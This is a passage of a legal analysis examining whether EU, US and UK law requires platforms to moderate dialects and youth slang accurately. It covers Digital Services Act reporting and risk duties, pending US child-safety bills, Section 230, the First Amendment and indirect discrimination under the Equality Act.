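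Very large platforms must report every six months. Article 42(2) additionally requires them to state how many people they assign to moderation for each official language of the member states, and to describe those people's qualifications and linguistic expertise. They must also break down the accuracy indicators from Article 15 by official language, though not by any other category. Platforms must report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, but Article 42(2) does not extend the language breakdown to those numbers, so a platform need not reveal whether it reverses more of its removals in Maltese than in German.

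A platform that reports having no Maltese-speaking moderators has complied with Article 42(2). A complainant can still use that figure, which the company itself supplied, as evidence on whether the platform met its process duties.

### Duties in individual cases

Article 14(4) requires companies of every size to apply the restrictions in their terms "in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights and interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. It therefore covers harmless posts that a platform deletes under its own rules, an area where the UK Act is weak.

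How much "diligent", "objective" and "proportionate" require is open to argument. A company can argue that its moderation is objective because it treats every post alike, just as it would argue that its moderation is consistent under the UK Act. It is harder to call the moderation diligent if the company knows that its classifier misreads a dialect and has done nothing about it. Whether the moderation is proportionate depends on what the company does after the classifier flags a post. In the invented example used for the UK, only 40% of the dialect posts that the classifier flagged were harmful. Suspending accounts automatically in that case looks disproportionate, while sending the posts to a reviewer who speaks the dialect probably does not.

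Article 14(4) may also help people who suffer from under-enforcement, because targets of abuse are among the parties whose interests the company must consider. Article 16(6) applies more directly to illegal content. When someone reports a post as illegal, the company has to decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the person if it used automated means. Rejecting a report of a threat because a classifier could not process the dialect is arguably not diligent.

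Article 17 requires a company to give users its reasons when it restricts their posts and to say, where relevant, that it used automated means. The duty covers demotion, so a platform generally must tell authors when it reduces their posts' visibility. In 2021, BSR found Meta demoting posts without telling their authors.

Article 20 gives users of all but the smaller platforms at least six months to complain free of charge. They can challenge a removal, a demotion or a suspension, and someone who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up, so the procedure covers both false positives and false negatives. Platforms must handle complaints without discrimination. "Appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave those decisions to software alone.

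One manager overseeing a largely automated process might satisfy the supervision requirement, and the Act does not expressly require anyone to read the language of the post. But it is difficult to see how a person who cannot understand Moroccan Arabic is appropriately qualified to decide whether a joke in Moroccan Arabic was a threat. If that person relies on machine translation, the complaint may fail for the same reason that the classifier went wrong. The requirement that staff be appropriately qualified is probably the best argument the Act offers an individual dialect speaker, although a successful complaint would restore only that post and would not change the classifier.

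Users who lose an appeal can go to a certified dispute body or to court. They can also complain to a Digital Services Coordinator under Article 53 and seek compensation under Article 54 for loss caused by an infringement. In practice, someone whose harmless joke was removed will rarely be able to prove a loss worth claiming. UK users have no equivalent right to sue over the safety duties.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

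Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and they impose process duties. Article 34 requires a company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Switching from older classifiers to large language models could qualify. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. The same assessment should therefore cover both missed threats and wrongful removals.

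The company must consider how its moderation systems influence these risks. Its assessment must also take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects, including when specific to a Member State". On any ordinary reading, a dialect is a linguistic aspect, and this wording, unlike Article 42(2), does not mention official languages. The word "including" also suggests that a linguistic aspect can count even if it is not specific to one country, as with a language that migrants speak in several.

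The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, support this reading. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties themselves. Under recital 84, companies should account for linguistic differences and assess whether their moderation processes, technical tools and resources are appropriate. Under recital 90, they should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks "and the measures they take". People whose harmless posts a classifier keeps deleting are affected by a measure, so a platform that consults only victims of abuse does not fully follow the recital.

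Companies have to keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years and hand them over if the Commission asks. Recital 85 says these should include data on the testing of algorithms. The Commission can therefore use a platform's test results to check whether it has ever tested its hate speech classifier on Moroccan Arabic, for example.

Platforms have some room to dispute whether a risk is "systemic", because the Act does not define the word and requires companies to weigh a risk's severity and probability. Recital 79 adds the number of people affected and how difficult the harm is to reverse. A platform might argue that errors affecting 20,000 speakers of a dialect are individual mistakes. The counterargument is that the errors all come from one system and will recur until the company changes it, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "systemic".

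Once a company has identified a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" tailored to it. The Act's examples include changing moderation processes, assigning more resources to them, and testing and adapting algorithms. Recital 87 mentions moderators' training and local expertise. A company must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights. If it lowered a classifier's threshold for removing posts in a dialect, it would have to justify deleting more harmless posts.

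### What the guidelines on minors add

Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security to a high standard, using appropriate and proportionate measures. Small companies are again exempt. The article mentions neither accuracy nor language. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) add some detail.

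The Commission's main recommendation on language is that moderation systems be "available and operational in the official language(s)" of the member state where the platform provides its service. A platform that operates in Malta but has no moderation in Maltese does not follow this recommendation, even if it discloses the gap. The Commission doesn't say how well the systems have to work, so one that makes many mistakes can still count as operational. The recommendation also leaves out languages without official status.

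Other recommendations suit youth speech better. Platforms should review their moderation policies so that they stay effective "as technologies and online behaviours change", which includes changes in slang. They should train moderators well and make human review available for content they suspect may harm minors. They should also involve minors in testing safety measures, including, where possible, minors from a range of linguistic backgrounds. These minors could explain, for example, that a skull emoji means laughter.

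The guidelines mention slang only in the part on search. Platforms should prevent their search features from recommending harmful content, for instance by blocking words, slang, hashtags or emoji that are well known to lead to it. The Commission points to a collection of more than 3,500 terms, emoji and slang expressions that drug dealers use. Such a list helps with code words that have a fixed meaning, but many slang expressions can be harmless or cruel depending on the context, so blocking every search that contains one would also block innocent searches.

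Another recommendation is that platforms take steps to avoid recommending certain content to minors, including posts that moderation tools have flagged but nobody has yet checked. This could make false positives worse for teenagers by hiding harmless jokes from them. Ofcom's planned measure on children's recommendation feeds carries the same risk.

The Commission was much stricter about software that checks users' ages. Platforms considering such software should give an overview of performance metrics, such as false positive and false negative rates. They should assess its accuracy against clear and public metrics, and make sure it is appropriate for all minors regardless of language and ethnic background. In the Commission's view, a method that fails these criteria is not appropriate or proportionate. In one of its examples, a fictional platform uses an age estimator with a margin of error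 of two years either way. The Commission considers the estimator inadequate because it admits many children who are too young and excludes many who are old enough.

For moderation, the Commission suggests that platforms share figures on how many reports they receive, how often they detect violations themselves and how they respond. Its examples do not include error rates. For age checks, the same document sets a demanding test of accuracy and fairness between languages, but it sets no such test for moderation. A complainant can still cite the section on age checks as a model of what a careful company would measure.

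The Commission has committed to applying the guidelines when it enforces Article 28, and the European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work together, confirms that the Commission now uses them as its benchmark. But a provider that follows them does not automatically comply with Article 28, whereas a UK provider that follows Ofcom's Codes counts as having met the related duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 28 with final authority. The Commission also committed to reviewing the guidelines within 12 months, so a formal complaint should quote the current version.

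### How far official languages reach

Four speakers on the same very large platform would have quite different protection. In the table below, the second column covers the accuracy figures in Article 42(2), and the third covers the recommendation on official languages, which applies for the benefit of minors.

| Speaker | Separate accuracy figure | Moderation in the language | Risk assessment (Article 34) | Careful enforcement and complaints (Articles 14 and 20) |
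|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese speaker in Malta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catalan speaker in Spain | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Moroccan Arabic speaker in Belgium | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| German teenager using slang | Only as German | Only as German | Probably | Yes |

The Maltese speaker does best, although Malta has little more than half a million people. Maltese is an official language of Malta and of the EU, so the platform must publish a figure for it and state how many moderators work in it. English is also an official language of Malta, but the platform cannot report on English alone, because Article 42(2) requires figures for each official language. The guidelines use the looser phrase "official language(s)", but the natural reading is that moderation should work in both.

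It is unclear whether Article 42(2) covers Catalan. Spain's constitution makes Castilian the official language of the state and allows other languages to be official in their own regions, including Catalan in Catalonia. Article 42(2) refers to the official languages "of the Member States", while the Act's rules on dispute bodies refer to those "of the institutions of the Union", a list that does not include Catalan. Lawmakers could have used the same words in both places if they had wanted the same list, so there is a respectable argument that Article 42(2) covers Catalan. The platform would reply that a language with official status in some regions is not an official language of Spain as a whole. That reply is at least as plausible, so relying on this point alone would be risky for a Catalan speaker. Article 34 covers linguistic aspects whatever a language's status, so it avoids this problem.

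For a Moroccan Arabic speaker in Belgium, the platform need not publish an accuracy figure for Arabic, let alone for the Moroccan dialect, because Arabic is not an official language of any member state. Maltese, which descends from a medieval dialect of Arabic, gets a figure because it is official in Malta. If she mixes Arabic with French, as many people do, the platform's language identifier may classify her posts as French, and any mistakes are then hidden in the French average. The provisions most useful to her are Article 34, because the gap in accuracy is a linguistic aspect of a risk to free expression and non-discrimination, and Article 20, when a particular decision is wrong.

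The German teenager writes in an official language, but the accuracy figure for German covers everyone who writes in it. It can hide poor results for slang, just as the overall figure in the UK example hid poor results for a dialect. A platform might also argue that "linguistic aspects" in Article 34 means languages and not slang. Even if that is right, the article separately lists the rights of the child and the protection of minors among the risks to assess. The teenager can also rely on Article 28, at least until turning 18.

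### Why the AI Act does not supply an accuracy rule

None of these provisions imposes an accuracy obligation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 seems more likely to contain one. Its Article 15, once it applies, will require companies to design high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to declare that level in the instructions for use. Article 10 will require them to examine training data for possible biases. Neither article sets an accuracy percentage, but they would give a dialect speaker considerable support for a complaint.

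The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not ordinarily apply to moderation. A system can be high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a machine or a medical device. Otherwise, its intended purpose must be on a list of uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, access to credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Moderating social media posts is not on the list. The entry on elections covers systems intended to influence how people vote, which is not the purpose of a hate speech classifier, although the posts it deletes may affect political debate.

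The same software could become high-risk in another setting. If an employer used a toxicity classifier to evaluate staff behaviour from chat messages, that use would fall within the entry on employment. A speaker of African-American English might then have more protection from the classifier at work than on a social media platform that uses the same product.

### Whether Articles 34 and 35 imply a duty to be accurate

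A complainant who wants an accuracy obligation therefore has to find it in the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk. The argument starts from the word "effective" in Article 35. A company has to examine its moderation systems and the linguistic aspects of its risks, then take measures that work. If it finds that its classifier misses 40 of every 100 threats in a dialect, and the figure is the same a year later, its measures are hardly effective. The company must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language. Article 42(2) makes most sense if lawmakers expected somebody to act on the accuracy figures. On this view, a platform has to reduce its errors in each language to a tolerable level, although the Act does not specify that level.

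A platform can reply that Article 35 lets it choose its own measures, since the article says that these "may include" those on its list. A platform with a weak dialect classifier could switch it off and hire reviewers, make abuse easier to report, or stop recommending posts from strangers. Any of these might reduce the harm without making the classifier more accurate. Even in a declared crisis, when the Commission can order a platform to act, Article 36(5) leaves the choice of specific measures to the platform, and it would be odd if platforms had less freedom in ordinary times. Article 8 also prohibits any general obligation to monitor what users post, and a platform could hardly guarantee that it catches 90% of threats in a dialect without scanning everything written in it.

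Article 8's ban on general monitoring obligations is a good argument against requiring a minimum level of recall, but not against requiring a minimum level of precision. A platform could meet a precision requirement by flagging fewer posts, so it would not have to scan more of them. A platform therefore cannot rely on Article 8 to answer a complaint about wrongful removals.

Platforms choose their own measures, but they do not have the final say on whether those measures work. In a crisis, the Commission can require a platform to reconsider measures that are not effective or proportionate. Under recital 145, a company that has infringed the rules for very large platforms is to draw up an action plan, and the Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient.

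Nothing in the Act's text supports requiring a particular error rate, so the platform has the stronger argument on that point. The complainant is right that results matter. Suppose two platforms discover that their classifiers miss 40 of every 100 threats in Moroccan Arabic. One keeps its classifier but hires Moroccan reviewers and prioritises reports in Arabic, and the number of people who see such threats falls by half. The other only retrains its classifier, which now misses 35 of every 100. The first has a good defence under Article 35 even though its classifier is less accurate. The second would struggle to show that its measures were effective.

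Platforms have little official guidance on where to draw the line. The European Board for Digital Services publishes a yearly report on systemic risks and the measures platforms take against them. The Board states that nothing in the 2026 edition is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35, and the report does not identify any measure as good or best practice. The Commission may issue guidelines on specific risks under Article 35(3). It could use them to recommend that platforms test their classifiers on the unofficial languages and dialects that many of their users speak, with the kind of metrics it already recommends for age checks.

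## What US federal bills and platform law would require

The United States has no federal law comparable to the Online Safety Act or the Digital Services Act. Congress has worked for more than four years on a narrower bill to protect children, but the House and Senate disagree about whether the bill should include a duty of care. Even if such a duty passed, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and the First Amendment would restrict it. Section 230 shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, and the First Amendment protects many of their choices about which posts to carry.

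On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It includes a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) without the duty of care. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved a competing KOSA that has one. Supporters then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul did so on 30 September. The Senate had by then left Washington until after the November elections, according to Ibrahim's opinion piece in *Reason*, *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

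### The Senate's duty of care

The quotations below come from the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as introduced in May 2025. The committee approved an amended substitute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the substitute's main provisions. Quotations in a formal argument about a particular clause should come from the substitute.

The duty would apply to social media platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. Non-profit organisations, schools and email services would be exempt. A minor is anyone under 17, so the duty would not protect 17-year-olds.

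When these companies build or introduce a "design feature", they would have to "exercise reasonable care" to protect minors from certain harms. As the Congressional Research Service lists them, the harms in the amended bill are:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
- diagnosable depression and anxiety related to compulsive use, and patterns of compulsive use themselves;
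- severe threats of physical violence;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling;
- financial harm from deceptive practices.

Under the 2025 text, the duty applies only where a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributed to it. This is a process duty, so a bad outcome alone would not prove a breach.

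KOSA defines a design feature as any component that will "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors". The bill's examples include infinite scrolling, notifications, rewards for frequent use, filters that alter a person's appearance, and personalised recommendation systems. The sponsors focused on design because they regard the bill as product safety law and don't want it to govern decisions about individual posts.

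A classifier that misses teenagers' slang fits the definition badly, because it is meant to remove posts or limit their reach, which if anything reduces activity. Someone could argue that the list of examples is open-ended and that teenagers spend more time on a platform that feels safe, but that reasoning would also make the password system a design feature, and the definition would exclude almost nothing.

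A more promising argument starts from the recommendation system, which the bill expressly covers. Suppose a fifteen-year-old watches a few dieting videos, and the platform begins to recommend posts that encourage starvation in coded slang. Its classifier was supposed to keep such posts out of recommendations but did not detect the slang. The recommendation system is the design feature and an eating disorder is a listed harm, so the weak classifier is evidence that the platform took too little care in building the system. If a friend had sent her the same posts in a group chat, there might be no design feature on which to base a claim.

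The duty does not require a platform to stop minors from deliberately searching for content, so a platform would have a good defence if a minor found harmful posts by typing in a coded word. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, recommend blocking slang that is well known to lead to harmful material.

The invented "let him cook" comments under a humiliating video of a schoolboy may not be covered. The 2025 text lists online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity, but the Congressional Research Service's summary of the amended list mentions only threats of violence. Even under the 2025 text, an enforcer would have to show that a design feature contributed to the harm, for instance by recommending the video to the boy's classmates.

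The bill also prohibits any government body from enforcing the duty on the basis of the viewpoint of users' protected speech. For example, an official could not treat a platform as careless for recommending posts that favour legalising cannabis. This gives dialect speakers little protection, because a dialect is not a viewpoint and the clause restrains only the government. A platform that responded to the duty by deleting more teenagers' jokes about death would not violate the clause, and the duty itself would not help those teenagers, because losing a harmless post is not a listed harm.

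### The House alternative

The House bill replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that suit their size and complexity. These must address severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and similar products, and financial deception. The list omits eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression and compulsive use. KOSA's lead sponsors, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, called the result "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026).

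For a complaint about a classifier, though, the House wording is broader in one way, because it does not depend on a design feature and a platform's practices and procedures plainly include moderation. A platform whose classifier misses the emoji that drug dealers use would have to explain why its procedures are reasonable anyway. Roll Call reports that the final version dropped a requirement for these policies to take technical feasibility into account. A platform could still argue that no available tool can interpret slang reliably, but only as part of its case that its procedures are reasonable.

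The table applies both bills to four invented errors on a platform that both of them cover.

| Error | Senate duty of care | House "reasonable policies" |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dealers' emoji missed | Only if a design feature contributed | Yes, if the procedures are unreasonable |
| Coded posts about starvation recommended to a fifteen-year-old | Probably | No |
| Ridicule missed under a humiliating video | Doubtful | No, unless it includes severe threats |
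| Harmless "I'm dead" comment deleted | No | No |

The House bill covers fewer services. It applies to those whose main purpose is sharing users' content and that have searchable profiles other users can follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that this might leave out some games, messaging apps and streaming services, where teenagers use a lot of slang.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the House bill alongside state attorneys general. States could still pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care.

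Either bill might also affect dialect speakers through age checks, although neither expressly requires platforms to verify age. Many of the safeguards apply to users the platform knows, or under the House bill should have known, to be minors. Roll Call reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects platforms to respond by checking identity documents and using software that estimates age from users' activity. Much American youth slang comes from African-American English, so software that treated these words as a sign of youth could put adult speakers of the dialect under restrictions meant for children.

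### Reporting by language, and the LISTOS Act

The Senate bill's reporting rules address language in more detail. Under the 2025 text, social platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users would have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit. They would have to state how much of the content that known minors view is in English and in the five other languages most used on the platform. They would also have to break down the reports of harm to minors they receive by language and describe, for those six languages, how often, how quickly and how substantively they respond. The auditor would have to consider whether risks and the effectiveness of safeguards differ between languages, and the FTC would have to consider such differences when it writes guidance.

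This duty to disclose some figures broken down by language could expose neglect. A platform might have to reveal, for example, that it answers nearly all reports in English on time but only half of those in Vietnamese. However, the "safeguards" are mostly account settings, such as limits on who can contact a minor. No clause requires platforms to report error rates for classifiers, so the bill would reveal less about moderation accuracy than Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act does.

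It would also reveal little about dialects. One clause refers to "different English and non-English languages", which could be read generously to include varieties of English, but the clauses that require figures treat English as a single language. Speakers of Navajo or Somali would rarely be among the five largest non-English groups. The House bill requires an annual audit too, and the Congressional Research Service's outline of it covers the handling of reports but mentions no breakdown by language.

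The Language-Inclusive Support and Transparency for Online Services (LISTOS) Act, a separate proposal from Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Representative Tony Cárdenas of California, addresses the problem directly. It would require large platforms to enforce their rules with reasonable consistency across languages, whether people or software do the moderating. Platforms would also have to publish information about their moderators and automated tools in different languages. The bill has not become law. Earlier versions lapsed with the Congresses that received them, and Cárdenas left the House in January 2025, so the bill is pending only if it has been reintroduced.

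A consistency rule would come closer to an accuracy obligation than anything in KOSA, because it would compare a platform's performance in other languages with its performance in English. If a classifier caught 90 of 100 threats in English and 60 of 100 in Spanish, the platform would struggle to call its enforcement consistent. It might answer that it spends as much per post on Spanish, since "consistent" can describe effort as well as results. It could also close the gap by moderating English less accurately. A comparison between languages would not help speakers of African-American English, because their posts count towards the English figure.

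### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly in response to a New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that moderated imperfectly was worse off than one that did not moderate at all. Section 230 removed this risk, so it protects companies whose moderation is inaccurate.

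Section 230's first main provision bars courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it to protect a company that had allegedly been slow to remove defamatory posts after a complaint. Courts have since rejected most claims that, in substance, fault a platform for leaving content up. A woman who sues a platform for failing to remove threats in her dialect will therefore usually lose, even if she can prove that it catches far more threats in standard English.

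The second provision protects a platform that removes material in good faith because it "considers" the material objectionable, even if the platform is mistaken. The writer of the deleted tweet about a dying phone would have to show bad faith, and an unintended classifier error is not bad faith. The argument for bad faith is stronger against a company that has known for years that its classifier misreads the dialect. But many courts never consider whether the platform acted in good faith, because they apply the first provision to removals too.

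Section 230 has gaps. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the company's own product, not anyone's post. A lawyer could similarly argue that a weak classifier is a defective product, but fixing it would mean removing more users' posts, which courts regard as a publisher's task. The law on recommendations is less settled. One appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230, while other courts have given recommendations more protection. Current lawsuits against platforms over addictive design are also testing where that protection ends.

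A claim based on a broken promise may be easier to bring. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the court that later decided *Lemmon* let a woman pursue a claim based on an employee's assurance that Yahoo would remove fake profiles of her. If a platform specifically promised that Spanish speakers would review every reported threat in Spanish, a user who relied on the promise might have a claim. General statements about keeping people safe are unlikely to be enough.

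Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, so a state would have difficulty creating a duty to moderate accurately. Congress could create one by amending or overriding Section 230, but the duty would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### The First Amendment

The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms moderate. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform such as Facebook makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules. A state may not override those choices to get the mix of views it prefers.

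The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to any accuracy obligation. A minimum level of recall would require platforms to remove most harmful posts, but much hateful and humiliating speech is constitutionally protected, so lawmakers could probably require removal only for narrow categories such as true threats and child sexual abuse material. A minimum level of precision would require platforms to leave up posts that their systems had rejected, which is close to what Texas attempted.

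A more defensible law would require a platform to moderate as it had told its users it would, without the government choosing which speech to allow. But someone would still have to decide whether a post in Moroccan Arabic was hateful under the platform's policy. If an official decided, the government's judgement would replace the platform's editorial judgement.

The majority in *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately to ask whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what is hateful. She did not decide the question, which matters more now that large language models are replacing older classifiers. A company that deletes a tweet because its model misread "finna" has hardly expressed an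 opinion about the tweet, though it could answer that it chose both the rule and the tool.

Process and disclosure duties are also vulnerable to First Amendment challenges, as two California cases in the federal appeals court for the western states show. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The requirement forced companies to give opinions about which speech is harmful and to act on those opinions. The children's risk assessment in section 11 of the UK's Online Safety Act would face much the same objection in an American court.

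Less than three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ordered a preliminary block on rules that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish error rates for each language looks somewhat safer, because courts are more lenient about compulsory factual statements by companies about their services. But a hate speech classifier's error rate depends on somebody's judgement of which posts were hateful. A law requiring platforms to publish their number of Vietnamese-speaking moderators would be easier to defend, because that figure involves no such judgement.

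Lawmakers have more room to regulate platforms when they are protecting children, though it is unclear how much more. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. That ruling concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, a category that doesn't include most posts about dieting or depression. Later that summer the Court let Mississippi enforce, while litigation continued, a law that requires platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to shield minors from several kinds of harmful material. That requirement is close to a duty of care. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the temporary outcome but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

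### Whether a duty about design regulates speech

KOSA's supporters answer that a duty covering platform design does not regulate speech. In a June 2026 Senate debate, one supporter compared platforms to cars and toaster ovens, which must meet safety standards, and called the virtual space the only industrial sector without any (Congressional Record, 2026). On this view, a platform should have to build safe features whatever its users post.

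Paul told the Senate that the duty would "inevitably lead" to the stifling of protected speech, Ibrahim reports. Roll Call reports that Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, made a related argument against the House bill. She argued that the government may pursue people who use a medium to cause harm but may not redesign the medium itself.

The supporters' argument is strong for features that do harm regardless of content, such as notifications that wake a child at three in the morning. Another *NetChoice v. Bonta* ruling, from September 2025, gives them some support, because the court left most of California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors in place. Their argument is weaker for eating disorders and suicidal behaviour, where much of the danger lies in what the recommended posts mean. It hardly works for a classifier, because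 sorting posts by what they mean is all a classifier does. A complaint that moderation misreads slang is therefore harder to present as a complaint about design the more directly it concerns accuracy.

Paul's prediction is also more plausible for dialects and slang than for standard English. A platform that faces penalties for missing harmful posts but none for wrongful removals has a reason to lower its removal thresholds. When a classifier is poor at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, catching each extra harmful post tends to mean wrongly removing more harmless ones. In the invented example at the start, dialect speakers already lost more harmless posts than other users, and a lower threshold would probably widen that gap.

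The reporting rules largely avoid this problem. Both bills would require a platform to answer reports of harm to minors, within 10 days for the largest services. The First Amendment objection is weaker here because a platform could comply without removing any particular post. The rules also apply whether or not a classifier understood the words. A teenager could explain in her report what "let him cook" means under that video, but neither rule guarantees that the person who reads it will know the slang.

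## Whether discrimination and data-protection law covers dialect and youth speech

Discrimination law and data-protection law apply to far more than platforms, and both let individuals sue, but they cover some kinds of speech better than others. In Britain, a Black 16-year-old can challenge a classifier that flags a dialect linked to her ethnicity too often, but she cannot bring the equivalent claim about teenage slang.

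### Indirect discrimination in Great Britain

In England, Wales and Scotland, Part 3 of the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, paid or free. It can therefore cover a social media platform, although a foreign company might dispute whether it applies to moderation done abroad. The Act protects nine characteristics, including race and age but not language. Race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins.

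A dialect speaker therefore has to connect the dialect to one of these. In *Gwynedd County Council v Jones* (1986), an appeal tribunal refused to treat Welsh people who speak Welsh and those who speak only English as separate racial groups. The connection is easier to prove for Moroccan Arabic, because most people in Britain who write it have Moroccan origins. It is harder for Multicultural London English, which young Londoners of many backgrounds speak.

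When a classifier scores only words, the better claim is indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010. The government's *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) explain that this occurs when a policy applies to everybody in the same way but particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of race, which such a classifier doesn't normally do.

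The claimant first identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that the platform applies to everyone. Deleting every post that a classifier scores above 0.9 is such a practice. If the platform argues, as it might under the Online Safety Act, that it ran the same classifier on every post, it concedes this first part of her case.

She must then show that the practice puts people of her ethnic group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The comparison is between groups of people, so a gap between dialects is not enough by itself. In the earlier invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless dialect posts and 2.2% of harmless posts in standard English, a ratio of 4.5. The table shows how that ratio changes when some members of the group write standard English and some outsiders write the dialect.

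| Share of harmless posts in the dialect: her group / everyone else | Wrongly flagged: her group | Wrongly flagged: everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 5% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 2.6 |
| 30% / 20% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 1.2 |

She has a strong case in the first row. The second row is closer to the case of a dialect that has spread well beyond one ethnic group, and a court might not regard that difference as a particular disadvantage.

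A claimant does not have to explain why the gap exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test at lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason. This matters for machine learning because even the company may be unable to explain why its classifier reacts to a particular word.

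The claimant must also have suffered the disadvantage herself, so she must show that the platform removed or hid her harmless posts. If she does, the platform loses unless it can justify the practice.

Section 19A, in force since January 2024, extends protection to people outside the disadvantaged group. A white Londoner whose posts in Multicultural London English keep disappearing could sue if the classifier particularly disadvantages Black people and he suffers substantively the same disadvantage. He would still have to prove that Black people are particularly disadvantaged.

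Nothing in section 19 limits it to wrongful removals. Relying on one classifier to catch threats in every dialect is also a practice, and if the classifier misses far more of the threats aimed at one ethnic group, that group is at a disadvantage.

### Why the Act does not help teenagers with age claims

An age group under the Equality Act can be any range of ages, such as 18 to 21, but section 28 excludes age from Part 3 where the people concerned are under 18. A 19-year-old could therefore sue for age discrimination over a classifier that keeps deleting harmless "I'm dead" comments, while a 17-year-old with the same comments and evidence could not.

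According to the explanatory notes, the ban on age discrimination in services was never meant to cover under-18s. A likely reason is that Parliament did not want providers to have to justify every routine difference in how they treat children, such as child fares and age limits. A classifier's difficulty with slang is a different matter, but section 28 makes no exception for it.

The 17-year-old might try section 19A, arguing that she suffers the same disadvantage as 18-to-21-year-olds. A court would probably see this as an attempt to avoid section 28. She can still rely on her other protected characteristics, so she can bring a race claim if the slang comes from a dialect linked to her ethnicity. She cannot combine age and race to complain about the treatment of young Black people as such. Section 14 would allow some combined claims, but it has never come into force and covers only direct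 discrimination.

### Justification and evidence

A platform can defend its practice as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Removing threats is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether the platform could have achieved it with less harm to dialect speakers. For example, the platform could send high-scoring dialect posts to a reviewer who knows the dialect before deleting them. It may object that this is slow and expensive. Courts accept cost as one consideration, but not as the whole justification.

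The platform has a stronger defence if the claimant wants a higher removal threshold for the dialect, because that would leave up more abuse, much of it aimed at the same community. This doesn't excuse a platform that never tested the classifier on the dialect, since it could hardly have weighed a disadvantage it had not looked for. Complying with Ofcom's Codes would not settle the claim either, because their safe harbour covers only duties under the Online Safety Act.

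Evidence is the larger problem. If a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the platform, but she needs group figures to prove those facts, and the platform holds them. A formal questionnaire procedure for discrimination claims used to help, but Parliament abolished it in 2014. She can ask the platform for the information it holds about her, but this will reveal only her own strikes and removals. Published tests of the same classifier would help, as would accuracy figures reported under the Digital Services Act if they cover her language. Otherwise she can pool records with other users, or start a claim and ask the court to order disclosure.

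A claimant normally has six months from the removal to sue. If the company did not intend to discriminate, the court must consider other remedies before awarding damages. A declaration that the practice is unlawful would probably help the community more than damages would.

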